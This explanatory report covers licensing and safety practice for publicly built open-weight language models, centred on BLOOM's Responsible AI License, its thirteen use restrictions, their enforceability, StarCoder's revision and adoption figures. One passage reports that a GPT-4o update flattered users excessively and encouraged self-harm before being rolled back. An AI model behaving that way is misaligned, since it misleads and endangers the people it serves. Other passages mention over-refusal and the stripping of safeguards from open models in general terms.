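# Licences, use restrictions and safety practice in publicly built open AI models

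## What public builders release and what they can still control

Companies build most large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and keep many of the strongest on their own servers. Universities, public research institutes and non-profit groups build a smaller number with public support and give them away. One of these is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre. In September 2025 they put it online for anyone to download, copy and change.

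There are good reasons to release models openly. Apertus was trained on text in 1,811 languages, many of which commercial developers have little reason to support. Outside researchers can examine how such a model works, and a hospital can run it on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall a model once it has been released to the public. Builders therefore have to take most of their measures against misuse beforehand.

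### Who counts

A public builder is a public institution, a university consortium or a publicly supported non-profit that trains and releases its own model. The Swiss universities clearly fit this definition. So does the consortium behind OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, which was trained on the European supercomputer Leonardo with co-funding from the European Union and released in December 2026.

Non-profits are harder to classify as public or private. EleutherAI, which began as a grassroots research community in the United States, trained some of the first large models that outsiders could study in full, and it worked with partners on Summit, a publicly funded American supercomputer. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, came out of BigScience, a research project led by the company Hugging Face, and was trained on a French public supercomputer. Ai2, a private non-profit research institute in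 Seattle, also receives public money.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) defines public AI by public support, public access and public accountability, and lists non-profits among the accountable institutions, along with governments, national laboratories and universities. Including non-profits is a little generous, since they answer to boards and funders that voters cannot remove. Still, it makes sense to count EleutherAI and Ai2, because they give away their weights as the universities do and lose control of them in the same way. University origins alone do not make a developer public. The Chinese developer Z.AI, for example, grew out of technology from Tsinghua University, but it is a company that sells products.

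### Weights, and two degrees of openness

A public builder releases a model's weights, which are a file of numbers. During training, a program has the model predict the next word or piece of a word in enormous amounts of text, and adjusts the weights after each attempt to make the next prediction slightly better. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion of these words and word pieces. People choose the text and the training method but not the individual weights, a fact that has legal consequences. The software that runs a finished model is fairly simple and easy to replace, so anyone who has the weights effectively has the model.

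An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. A fully open model also comes with its code, its training recipes, and either the training data or the means to rebuild it. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Apertus team published its source code, intermediate versions of the model, evaluation tools, and scripts that reconstruct the training data. The paper describes Apertus as the leading fully open model of its day. A year later, Abu Dhabi's university for artificial intelligence released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. Combs (2026), in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models*, described them as the largest fully open models.

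Full openness is rare outside this group. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of training data expected by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The European OSAI Index uses a finer scale, grading models on fourteen criteria, from training data to the licence. In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed four tiers, which would keep the label "Open Weights" for models without use restrictions and call those with restrictions "Weights Available". In common usage, "open-weight" still covers both.

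The difference matters for safety as well as scholarship. Tan and colleagues point out that outsiders who have only the weights can observe how a model behaves but cannot check the builder's explanation of why. With the data and code, they can look for the cause. The data and code would also let a well-funded outsider train the model again without the builder's precautions, although few outsiders have the 4,096 processors that the Apertus team used at its peak.

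### Before release: data, tuning and tests

The builder's influence starts with the choice of training text. The Apertus team left out web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and it filtered toxic material and personal information from the rest. A builder can also remove text on a dangerous subject, hoping that the model never learns it.

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Prelude 9B is still a base model. OpenEuroLLM warns that it has no refusal behaviour and that nobody should deploy it as a chatbot without further training and safety work.

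Safety tuning is part of that further training. The builder shows the model examples of good and bad answers until it learns, for example, to refuse to help plan an attack or to reply with care to someone who mentions suicide. This tuning can also cause over-refusal, where the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For instance, it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the request contains the word "kill". A model that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal score, so a count of refused harmful requests means little without a count of the harmless ones it also refused.

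Builders then test the model. Some tests are fixed lists of questions that produce a score. In red-teaming, people or other programs deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, to find its weaknesses while they can still be fixed. If a model stays on its maker's servers, the maker can reasonably test it as users will encounter it, but models with open weights need more testing. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.AI, that the builder should test what a capable person could turn the model into by modifying it. Ordinary questions and answers reveal only a lower bound on the model's worst behaviour.

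Safety testing is useful because the builder can respond by retraining the model or holding it back, so a builder without the money or time to do either benefits less. Tan and colleagues say that red-teaming and safety tuning need sustained investment, which volunteer communities and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide. Part of the work then falls to whoever adopts the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues caution that Apertus may still produce toxic or otherwise unsafe text and needs extensive adaptation and additional testing before real use.

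### The terms of release

A builder can release a model in steps. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3, then widened access through its own service, and released the weights last. A milder measure is a gated download, which requires users to identify themselves and accept stated conditions, so the builder at least knows who took the first copies.

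Nearly every release carries a licence. Copyright law forbids people to copy, alter or distribute someone else's work without permission, and a licence gives that permission, usually with conditions. A person who breaks the conditions has no permission and infringes the copyright, even if they never agreed to the licence or dealt with the owner. The conditions can therefore still apply when the work passes from one person to another.

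A permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, sets very few conditions. Anyone may use the model, change it, and build and sell products based on it, so long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text (Apache also requires them to mark the files they changed). These licences deliberately allow use for any purpose, because the Open Source Initiative does not approve licences that discriminate between fields of use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, had permissive licences in January 2026. Only 21.2% of the 500 referred to an acceptable use policy, a separate document that lists what users may not do.

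Some builders still want to forbid certain uses. BigScience wrote the prohibitions into BLOOM's licence. The Apertus team chose Apache 2.0 and added a separate acceptable use policy. Chae and colleagues regard this type of arrangement as unstable. They see no room for limits on use because Apache grants broad rights and lists exhaustively the conditions for passing the work on. Companies increasingly write their own terms, which can impose duties well beyond attribution, as the law firm Cooley notes in *Unlocking the Weights* (2026).

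An acceptable use policy normally works as a contract, so users must agree to it. If a user has to click "I accept" before downloading the model, the builder can use that click as evidence of agreement. If the policy is only linked on the page, American courts have generally doubted that it binds users who had no notice of it. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a student accepts the policy, downloads the model and gives it to a friend, the student may be in breach of contract, but the friend isn't bound because they never agreed to the policy.

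Builders may not be able to rely on copyright to enforce a model's licence. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue that American law probably gives no copyright in weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. It also excludes procedures and methods of operation, which is arguably what weights are. Copyright does protect compiled software, which is just as unreadable to humans, but Henderson and Lemley argue that compiled software is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original. No court has settled the question. In Europe, the law firm Schoenherr shares the concern and concludes that restrictions on a downloaded model may hold only where the user has a contract with the provider.

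If they are right, a licence full of prohibitions loses most of its force against anyone who got the model second-hand, while a permissive licence is barely affected because it imposes almost no conditions. In practice, Henderson and Lemley found no model developer that had gone to court by the end of 2024 for damages or an injunction over a breach of its use terms, even though people were openly using image models to make sexual pictures of others without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, eventually sued over such pictures.

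### What is left once a stranger has a copy

Many builders also host their model themselves, as a chatbot or through an API, which gives them the same controls over that service as any company. They can screen questions and answers, look for patterns of abuse, close accounts and replace the model quickly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which runs on its own servers. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

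| Point of control | After a stranger has the weights |
|---|---|
| Training data | The copy still lacks what the model never learned, though a user can teach it or supply the material |
| Safety tuning | Travels with the copy until someone removes it |
| Tests before release | Informed a decision that the builder can no longer reverse |
| Gated download | Ends when the first recipient passes the file on |
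| Licence | Holds on paper, but the builder must find the offender and may have no copyright to enforce |
| Hosted service | Covers only the people who use the builder's own service |

Most builders put their effort into safety tuning, but people with moderate skill can undo it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models altered specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one competent team has stripped out a model's refusals and uploaded the result, ordinary users can simply download it, as Tse and colleagues observe. A company can also weaken safeguards by accident when it trains a model further on innocent material. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removing them burdensome.

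The tuning is still useful, because a school that installs a model unchanged also gets the refusals, as does the teenager who talks to it. But the tuning cannot stop someone who has decided to get around it. The choice of training data is the better defence against that person, and Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable available. However, a model without dangerous knowledge can still work with a dangerous document that someone gives it.

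Public builders lose most of their influence over a model on the day they release it, and some of what remains rests on untested law. Their legal duties depend partly on how much computation went into training, and Tse and colleagues would ask only for lighter measures for models well below the level of the most capable systems. A builder that spends public money and invites everyone to build on the result might owe the public more than that, or at least a plain account of what it tested and what it left to others.

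## BLOOM and its Responsible AI License

BigScience released the weights of BLOOM for free in July 2022, under a licence that forbids thirteen uses. The RAIL Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers who promote Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs), describes the BLOOM licence in its *FAQ* as the first open licence specifically for a machine-learning model. The initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a licence that restricts what people may do with a model and requires anyone who passes the model on to impose at least the same restrictions. Tens of thousands of later models carry licences of this family.

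### A thousand volunteers and a public supercomputer

BigScience began with conversations in late 2020 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and staff of GENCI and IDRIS, the bodies that own and run the French public supercomputer Jean Zay. According to *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the organisers were troubled that companies were training the largest language models in private, without oversight from other researchers or the people the models were most likely to hurt. The organisers applied for a public grant of computing time and opened the project to anyone who wanted to help.

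More than 1,200 people registered for BigScience and were spread across 30 working groups, on subjects from engineering to law. The organisers later traced direct contributions to 365 of them. BigScience could not pay anyone because it never became a legal entity. Setting one up would have taken too long, and an informal project let people with jobs in industry join without formal approval from their managers. Akiki and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since contributors worked unpaid and Hugging Face often had to use its own staff to meet deadlines. Without legal status, BigScience also could not own a model or go to court over one.

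*BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 176 billion weights, trained on 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Training took about three and a half months on 384 processors, less than a tenth of the number the Apertus team used at its peak three years later.

### Why BigScience wrote its own terms

BigScience had built BLOOM for research and wanted speakers of its many languages to be able to examine it wherever they lived or worked. That ruled out offering the model only through its own service, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the participants also thought some uses of the model harmful and did not want to release it without conditions. BigScience put the source code under Apache 2.0, but not the weights. In a summary for the OECD's catalogue entry,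 *BigScience BLOOM Responsible AI License (RAIL) 1.0*, the project argued that an open licence does nothing in itself to make the use of a model responsible.

The participants first discussed a non-commercial licence. They gave up the idea because they found commercial use hard to define, and because the profit motive often had little to do with the danger. The point about profit seems right, since a police force makes no money from profiling asylum seekers, while a restaurant does make money from translating its menu. Jernite and colleagues therefore chose to restrict particular uses, regardless of who the user was.

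The legal idea behind BLOOM's licence came from *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022), which first circulated in 2020. Danish Contractor later worked with BigScience on its release terms. The paper observes that companies and institutes had published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI that nobody could enforce, while legislators were slow to act. Software owners, however, already used licences to control their customers, for instance by limiting a program to internal use or to certain countries. The paper proposed that AI developers add conditions on behaviour in the same way. A developer could then sue a user who broke them for breach of contract or for infringing the developer's intellectual property.

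The paper shows how to write such conditions by converting existing documents into clauses. It takes a ban on using a model to spread lies or propaganda from the Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI. It also draws on factsheets in which developers describe their models' weaknesses. One image-captioning model always produced a guess, even for kinds of object that were not in its training data, so the sample clause forbids using it to describe the surroundings to people with impaired vision. A restriction can therefore cover a harmless purpose for which the model is not good enough. The paper also warns against vagueness, citing a well-known software licence with the condition that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil," which most people can persuade themselves they meet.

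### What users may do, and what they must pass on

The BigScience licence of 19 May 2022 is generous in most respects (BigScience, 2022). Every contributor grants every user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, modify and distribute the model. Contributors also grant a patent licence, which ends if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. Users may build commercial products and choose their own terms for them. The licence covers the weights, including versions saved during training, but not the training data.

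All of this is subject to conditions, the most important of which is the flow-down clause in paragraph 4. Anyone who distributes BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in whatever agreement governs the recipient, and tell recipients that the restrictions apply. They must also supply a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing copyright notices. Paragraph 5 adds that they must require their own users to comply. The RAIL Initiative compares this with copyleft, the rule in some software licences that whoever distributes a modified program must offer it on the same terms. BLOOM's clause differs in that it passes on a list of prohibitions rather than a freedom to reuse the work.

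Two definitions give the clause a broad scope. "Distribution" includes offering the model through a website or an API, so a company cannot avoid the clause by keeping its version on its own servers. A "derivative" need not contain any of BLOOM's weights. If someone trains a small new model to imitate a million answers written by BLOOM, a technique known as distillation, the new model also counts as a derivative. The clause probably would not bind strangers who find the answers online, since, as Henderson and Lemley point out, terms of use do not pass to others along with a model's output.

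BigScience claims no rights in the model's output. Under paragraph 6, users are accountable for what they generate and what they do with it, and they may not use the output in any way the licence forbids. BigScience supplies the model "as is" and excludes liability for damage as far as the law allows.

In paragraph 7, BigScience reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically and to modify its output. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. These terms would be ordinary for a model that BigScience hosted itself, but they are odd here because BigScience cannot change a file of weights on someone else's computer, and the licence does not oblige users to install anything that would make this possible. The RAIL Initiative explains that the drafters had in mind a critical failure, after which people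 should move to a corrected model. Some users feared that they would have to bear the cost of every update, even one that made the model worse, and the drafter of a later licence in the family removed the duty to update.

### The thirteen restrictions

Attachment A lists the forbidden uses. They apply to BLOOM and to all its derivatives.

| Clause | Forbidden use |
|---|---|
| (a) | Breaking any applicable law or regulation |
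| (b) | Exploiting or harming minors, or attempting to |
| (c) | Generating or spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others |
| (d) | Generating or spreading personal information that could serve to harm someone |
| (e) | Generating or spreading content, in any context, without a clear statement that the text is machine-generated |
| (f) | Defaming, disparaging or otherwise harassing others |
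| (g) | Impersonating others, or attempting to |
| (h) | Fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights, or that create or change a binding obligation |
| (i) | Uses that discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or personality, whether by intent or in effect |
| (j) | Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm |
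| (k) | Uses that discriminate against or harm people because of legally protected characteristics, whether by intent or in effect |
| (l) | Providing medical advice or interpreting medical results |
| (m) | Generating or spreading information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum, such as predictions that someone will commit fraud or another crime |

The proof needed to establish a violation varies widely between clauses. Clause (c) requires proof that the information was false and that the user meant to harm someone. For (i) and (k), a discriminatory effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. Clauses (e) and (l) require no harm at all, so medical advice breaks the licence even if it is accurate and helpful.

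Jernite and colleagues list the draft EU AI Act among the sources for the licence's use restrictions, along with participants' opinions and scientific evidence. Clauses (i) and (j) resemble the draft's proposed bans on social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. Clause (m) is stricter than the draft, because it covers fields that the draft treated as high-risk but would have permitted under conditions. Read literally, it prevents a refugee charity from using the model to translate an asylum application, as well as a police force from using it to predict who will commit a crime.

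### The charter, the model card and the tests

In the preamble, BigScience gives two further sources for the restrictions, its ethical charter and the model card. The charter was an agreement among the participants, who committed themselves to inclusivity, openness and responsibility. They debated it in fortnightly meetings and written comments, and adopted the final version through a questionnaire. The charter placed no duties on outsiders, and BigScience says in the preamble that it does not want to impose the community's values on users. The licence nevertheless turns some of those values into conditions that users have to meet.

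A model card is a document that describes a model, its intended uses and its limits. In BLOOM's card, BigScience puts high-stakes settings and critical decisions out of scope. A copy of the card's text on Hugging Face says this is because the model produces statements that look factual but may be wrong. It lists medicine, law, politics and finance as fields to avoid, and advises against scoring people for jobs, education or credit. The card goes further than the licence, but only the licence purports to bind anyone. A bank that used BLOOM to summarise company accounts would be going against the card, but it would probably not be breaking the licence if it labelled the summaries as machine-generated.

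BigScience had settled the list of restrictions by 19 May 2022, but at the end of June Jernite and colleagues still described the evaluation suite as in development, so the list could not have drawn on its full results. Most of the tests that Le Scao and colleagues eventually reported measured usefulness: translation, summaries, computer code and the grammar of various languages. The closest to a safety test was a study of bias, which they called preliminary. It used 1,677 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive", and asked the model which of the two was more likely or realistic. A model with no preference for stereotypes should pick the stereotyped sentence about half the time. BLOOM picked it in 49.8% of cases in English and 50.6% in French, which Le Scao and colleagues took as a sign that the model was broadly free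 of bias.

That reading is generous, because a model that did not understand the question would also score about 50%, and BLOOM's average results on several tests of English comprehension were close to chance. The study covered two of the 46 languages, and earlier researchers had found faults in the original set of sentences. Jernite and colleagues had themselves cautioned that such tests can reveal serious bias but cannot rule it out. In a separate English-language comparison, the HELM benchmark team found BLOOM slightly more toxic than the average model, average on bias and among the best on fairness.

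None of these tests measured whether BLOOM would help someone who asked for something dangerous. Le Scao and colleagues report no red-teaming, and BigScience did no safety tuning. It did train a second version, BLOOMZ, on a large collection of tasks phrased as instructions, but this was meant to improve the model's performance on tasks it had not seen before. BLOOM itself is a base model and did not refuse requests for the thirteen uses the licence forbids, so the licence and the model card were nearly the only safeguards against misuse.

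### A health chatbot built on BLOOM

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that answers patients' questions. It downloads BLOOM for free and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of text, in this case medical leaflets and transcripts of consultations. The licence permits this, but the fine-tuned model is a derivative, so all thirteen restrictions apply to it. The RAIL Initiative reaches the same conclusion in its own example of a commercial chatbot.

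Under clause (l), the company's chatbot may book appointments, give the clinic's opening hours or help a patient write a letter of complaint, but it may not tell a patient whether to stop taking a tablet or explain what a blood test shows. It is unclear whether the chatbot may give general information about diabetes, because the licence does not define "medical advice". Better training does not help, because the clause makes no exception for accuracy or for supervision by a doctor. Under the guidance in the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduced a general version of BLOOM's licence, a company that considers its use harmless can ask the licensor for special permission. The *FAQ* applies the same procedure to a company that has fixed the weakness behind a restriction. But BLOOM's licensor is "the participants of BigScience", and it is hard to see which of them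 could give a binding answer.

If the company drops the advice and keeps the appointments, the chatbot must still make clear that a machine wrote its replies (e), and it must not refuse anyone treatment by a fully automated decision that damages their legal rights (h). Because a website counts as distribution, the company must also put the restrictions into its terms of service, tell users about them and provide a copy of the licence. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, the Korean operator's instructions for complying with the licence, similarly says that anyone who fine-tunes BLOOM must apply the same or equivalent restrictions, and that a provider of a service must take measures to prevent misuse by its users. If the company promises its customers that the chatbot works, it does so at its own risk and must indemnify BigScience's contributors against any resulting claims.

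The patients' position is less clear. A patient who accepts the company's terms of service is contractually bound by the restrictions in them. A patient who posts the chatbot's text on a forum under their own name, without saying that a machine generated it, breaches clause (e). The licence may also apply to patients directly, because its definition of "You" includes anyone who uses the model in an application such as a chatbot. But most patients will never have heard of BLOOM, so a court might well hesitate to find that they had agreed to its licence.

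If a hospital buys the fine-tuned weights to run on its own machines, the sales contract must include the restrictions, and the hospital must impose them on its own users. If the company leaves them out of the contract, BigScience would have to rely on the copy of the licence, which the hospital may not have received.

### The complaint about labelling

After the release, BigScience asked for comments on the licence, and yjernite opened the discussion with the post *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*. A researcher with the username murawaki replied with an objection to clause (e). The researcher worked on linguistic steganography, which hides a secret message inside ordinary-looking text so that a censor does not notice it. Language models are good at this because they can phrase the same content in many natural ways, and the choice of phrasing can encode the message.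 The technique fails if the text is labelled as machine-generated. Existing systems were only demonstrations, but the researcher thought they might one day help people evade censorship, and feared for the whole field if the clause came into wide use.

BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point with other members. The clause stayed in BLOOM's licence and in the general version, which the project had published before the complaint. Stability AI and the research group CompVis had already removed it, along with the ban on impersonation, when they adapted the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The RAIL Initiative records the deletion without giving a reason. A steganographer could ask for special permission, as the health company could, but people who later needed the tool would be unlikely to want to apply for their own.

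The researcher was right about the wording of the clause. It applies "in any context" and has no exception for research, private use or text that a person has since revised. A translator who drafts a leaflet with BLOOM and corrects every line would still have to label it. BigScience had a real concern that people would use language models to produce fake news and fake personalities in bulk. Contractor and colleagues had addressed the same concern with a narrower sample clause, which forbids imitating human characteristics in a way that confuses other people. That clause would have allowed the translator's unlabelled leaflet, but perhaps not the steganographer's use.

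California has since passed a law that enforces labels through licences. As Henderson and Lemley describe it, the state's AI Transparency Act makes providers embed a hidden marker in generated content and require their licensees by contract to keep the marking function working. A provider who learns that a licensee has disabled it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. BigScience's licence has no comparable procedure and no clause that ends a user's rights for a forbidden use. Contractor and colleagues had included such a clause in their model licence, with a right to demand all copies back and to publicise the violation for a year.

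### Who could sue

The flow-down clause requires each distributor to make the restrictions enforceable. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, asked, "Enforceable by who?" He was writing about the general version of the licence, but BLOOM's contains the same sentences he criticised. In his example, BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He asked whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company would have to sue, and whether BigScience could sue the company if it did nothing.

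Mitchell could not tell from the text who could enforce the licence against the harasser. The company has a contract with the harasser and could presumably act on it, but its only duty may be to include the right terms in that contract. Paragraph 5 obliges the company to "require" its users to comply, which Mitchell thought could be argued to mean making them agree to the terms, sending a warning or going to court. Unless the licence itself forms a contract between BigScience and the harasser, BigScience would need a copyright in the model to sue. The victim has neither a contract nor a copyright, but a court could still allow the victim to sue if it decided that the parties to the contract had meant to benefit people in that position. When Mitchell wrote, the non-profit Software Freedom Conservancy was using a similar argument against the television maker Vizio to enforce a software licence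 it had not written.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports a harsher view that such use restrictions are ineffective, because licensees need not enforce them and the original developer cannot sue people who get the model from a licensee. It also notes that the restrictions may not apply to other software that only receives the model's output.

BLOOM's licence is even harder to enforce because the licensor is a group of several hundred people in 38 countries with no legal entity behind them. Some of them might be able to sue as individuals. Hugging Face might also be able to sue, since the definition of "Licensor" includes those who distribute the model. Anyone suing for infringement would also face uncertainty over whether copyright protects model weights, a question on which Chae and colleagues still found no settled precedent in August 2026.

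The drafters never expected many lawsuits. According to the RAIL Initiative, enforcement is up to whoever releases the model, and the restrictions deter misuse because enforcement is always possible. It advises developers to talk to the offender first, then ask the site hosting the offending model to remove it, and go to court only as a last resort. Removal is the most practical of these measures because it doesn't require a judge and a derivative published without the restrictions is easy to find. But it cannot stop a company from misusing BLOOM on its own machines, where a violation is also hard to detect. Contractor and colleagues had suggested audits or regular reports for such cases, but BLOOM's licence provides for neither.

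Deterrence may work better than its critics allow, at least with large companies. Contractor and colleagues point out that corporate lawyers check the licence of every tool before their colleagues may use it, and will often enforce a restriction on their own company to avoid the risk of being sued. SK Telecom's guide shows this caution. Mitchell agreed that a credible threat can deter people who can be found and have something to lose, but he thought the threat could have been much more credible. A stronger licence would clearly bind every user, require distributors to enforce the terms and report suspected violations, and let the victims of misuse sue. Letting victims sue would probably have made the most difference to BLOOM, because a victim has a motive to go to court that a scattered group of volunteers lacks. But it would not have applied to a harasser who never accepted any terms.

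There is no record of anyone enforcing BLOOM's licence. Contractor and colleagues had warned that licences are useful only if they are enforced, and that otherwise they risk becoming another way for developers to look ethical. Stable Diffusion's licences, which descend from BLOOM's, forbid harassing others. Henderson and Lemley regard lawsuits over the sexual images people made with the model as perfect test cases, which some lawyers would probably have taken on for free, but no developer brought one.

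## How use-restricted licences spread, and the case against them

In May 2023, a year after BigScience settled BLOOM's licence, some of the same people issued a revised version for StarCoder, a language model that writes code. StarCoder came from BigCode, a research collaboration organised by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow. Because companies run it, BigCode is not strictly a public builder, but its licence was the first serious test of BigScience's ideas with commercial lawyers.

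### What BigCode changed for companies

The OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) explains why BLOOM's flow-down clause might deter companies. Their lawyers would have to interpret the restrictions, match them with similar ones in existing contracts, and perhaps rewrite those contracts to include the same list. BigCode therefore set up a task force to test the clauses on some commercial contracts.

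An interim version, BigCode's *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License*, still contained the old clause. The final text, in AboutCode's *BigCode Open RAIL-M v1 License Agreement*, lets distributors either copy the restrictions or write a similar set that achieves the same purpose. BigCode gives the example of a company that builds a coding assistant on StarCoder. If the company's contracts already require customers to follow the product documentation, it can add the restrictions to that documentation without changing the contracts.

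This is convenient, but each distributor now decides whether its own wording has the same effect. After three or four companies have passed the model along, the last user's terms could differ noticeably from the original. BigCode limits this problem by requiring distributors to pass on a copy of the original licence and the model card. Anyone who changes the model must document the changes to at least the same standard. BigCode also dropped the unpopular requirement to run the latest version.

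The new licence also makes it clearer that people who download StarCoder have agreed to its terms. They must accept the licence before downloading, and its last paragraph describes it as a contract as well as a licence. Mitchell had complained that the earlier text told distributors to "require" their users to comply but never plainly said that users had to agree to anything. BigCode fixed this, but it also removed the sentence about requiring compliance, which Mitchell thought might oblige distributors to act against users who broke the terms. Distributors now have less of a duty to police their users.

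The list of forbidden uses grew from thirteen to fourteen, but most of the changes made it narrower.

| Subject | BLOOM | StarCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated text without a label | Forbidden in any context | Forbidden in public contexts |
| Medical advice | Forbidden | Forbidden if intended to replace a professional's advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration and asylum | No generating or spreading information for use in these fields | No fully automated decisions in these fields |
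| Binding obligations created by a fully automated decision | Forbidden | Allowed with a clear statement that a machine created them |
| Discrimination | Forbidden whether by intent or in effect | Forbidden if intended |
| Malware | Not mentioned | Forbidden |

StarCoder's licence avoids several of the odd results of BLOOM's. A refugee charity could use StarCoder to translate an asylum application, and a health chatbot could explain a blood test as long as nobody intended it to replace a doctor. But a police force could also use the model to predict who will commit a crime, if an officer made the final decision. An employer whose screening program unintentionally rejected more women would break the licence only where the law already forbids this, because the licence still bans illegal uses. Companies can comply with these terms more easily, partly because the terms require less of them.

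BigCode released SantaCoder, a smaller model, under the same licence, according to its Hugging Face page. BigCode kept the licence for StarCoder2 in 2024, but few others adopted it.

### A quarter of licensed models, then an eighth

Use-restricted licences spread quickly at first. In *The Growth of responsible AI licensing* (2023), the think tank Open Future found that OpenRAIL's share of licensed models on Hugging Face rose from 0.5% in September 2022 to 7% in January 2023. Permissive software licences still covered more than 80% of licensed models, so Open Future thought the new licences had made little difference so far.

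A year later, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) published a larger count in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*. It covered the 174,163 model repositories (model pages with their files) on Hugging Face that stated a licence in January 2024. RAIL licences applied to 41,700 of them, or 24%, second only to Apache. By the same method, RAIL's share had been 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023, slightly above Open Future's figures. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT and the Creative Commons licences, as the most popular models mostly had other licences.

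Much of the growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 under an adapted version of BLOOM's licence. Thousands of hobbyists trained their own versions to produce images in particular styles, and the flow-down clause required them to keep the restrictions. McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under use-restricted licences, which they attribute to Stable Diffusion.

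Nobody seems to have calculated Stable Diffusion's exact share of RAIL adoption, but later figures give a rough idea. The Critical Science Reading Group's slides, *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025), list 77,022 models with OpenRAIL licences in June 2025. Of these, 34,852, or 45%, had one of the two licences written for Stable Diffusion. Another 37,240 had only a general OpenRAIL label, so their origin is unclear. Excluding those, the Stable Diffusion licences account for 88% of the total. BLOOM's own licence covered 1,785 models and StarCoder's 1,431. RAIL licences therefore spread much more because of one popular image generator than because of thousands of separate decisions about responsible use.

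By 2025 the share of models with RAIL licences had fallen by half. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models, almost 650,000 of them licensed. Of the licensed models, 12.1% had RAIL licences and 61.5% had open-source licences. The number of RAIL models had nearly doubled since January 2024, but the number of other models had grown much faster. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) surveyed about 2.9 million models in May 2026 and found that OpenRAIL was the third most common licence, after Apache and MIT. Nearly 70% of the models had no licence, and more than two thirds of the rest had one approved by the Open Source Initiative.

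Some developers changed their minds about use restrictions. Stable Diffusion's licence went from use-restricted to open-source and back again, as McDuff and colleagues recount in their 2025 paper. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Ai2 dropped the use restrictions on its training data, which allowed it to release its models under Apache 2.0.

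### Seventy-seven clauses

In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues also compared 77 clauses from seven licences, including those for BLOOM, StarCoder and Meta's Llama 2. Two of the researchers independently sorted the clauses by the use each restricted, then grouped them into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The other restrictions varied with the technology and the developer's concerns. The licence for GRID, a robotics platform, forbade the active deployment of weapons, while StarCoder's interim licence forbade generating malware.

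Four people who had released language models, code models, robotics software or computer-vision software under use-restricted licences explained their choice in interviews. They wanted to share their work but worried about what others would do with it. They also found licences hard to write. One said that this was outside the team's expertise and would have taken resources they did not have, and another said that people struggle to tell modified licences apart.

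McDuff and colleagues concluded that developers needed standard clauses with some room for choice. They built a website that assembles a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones, and people used it to create 308 licences in fourteen months. This suggests demand, though it is small compared with the hundreds of thousands of models with Apache licences.

The interviews are better evidence of why people like these licences than of whether they work. All four interviewees had chosen one, so the study included nobody who had considered a RAIL licence and rejected it. Several of the researchers had also helped to write RAIL licences, so they were well placed to explain them but hardly neutral.

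### The open-source objection

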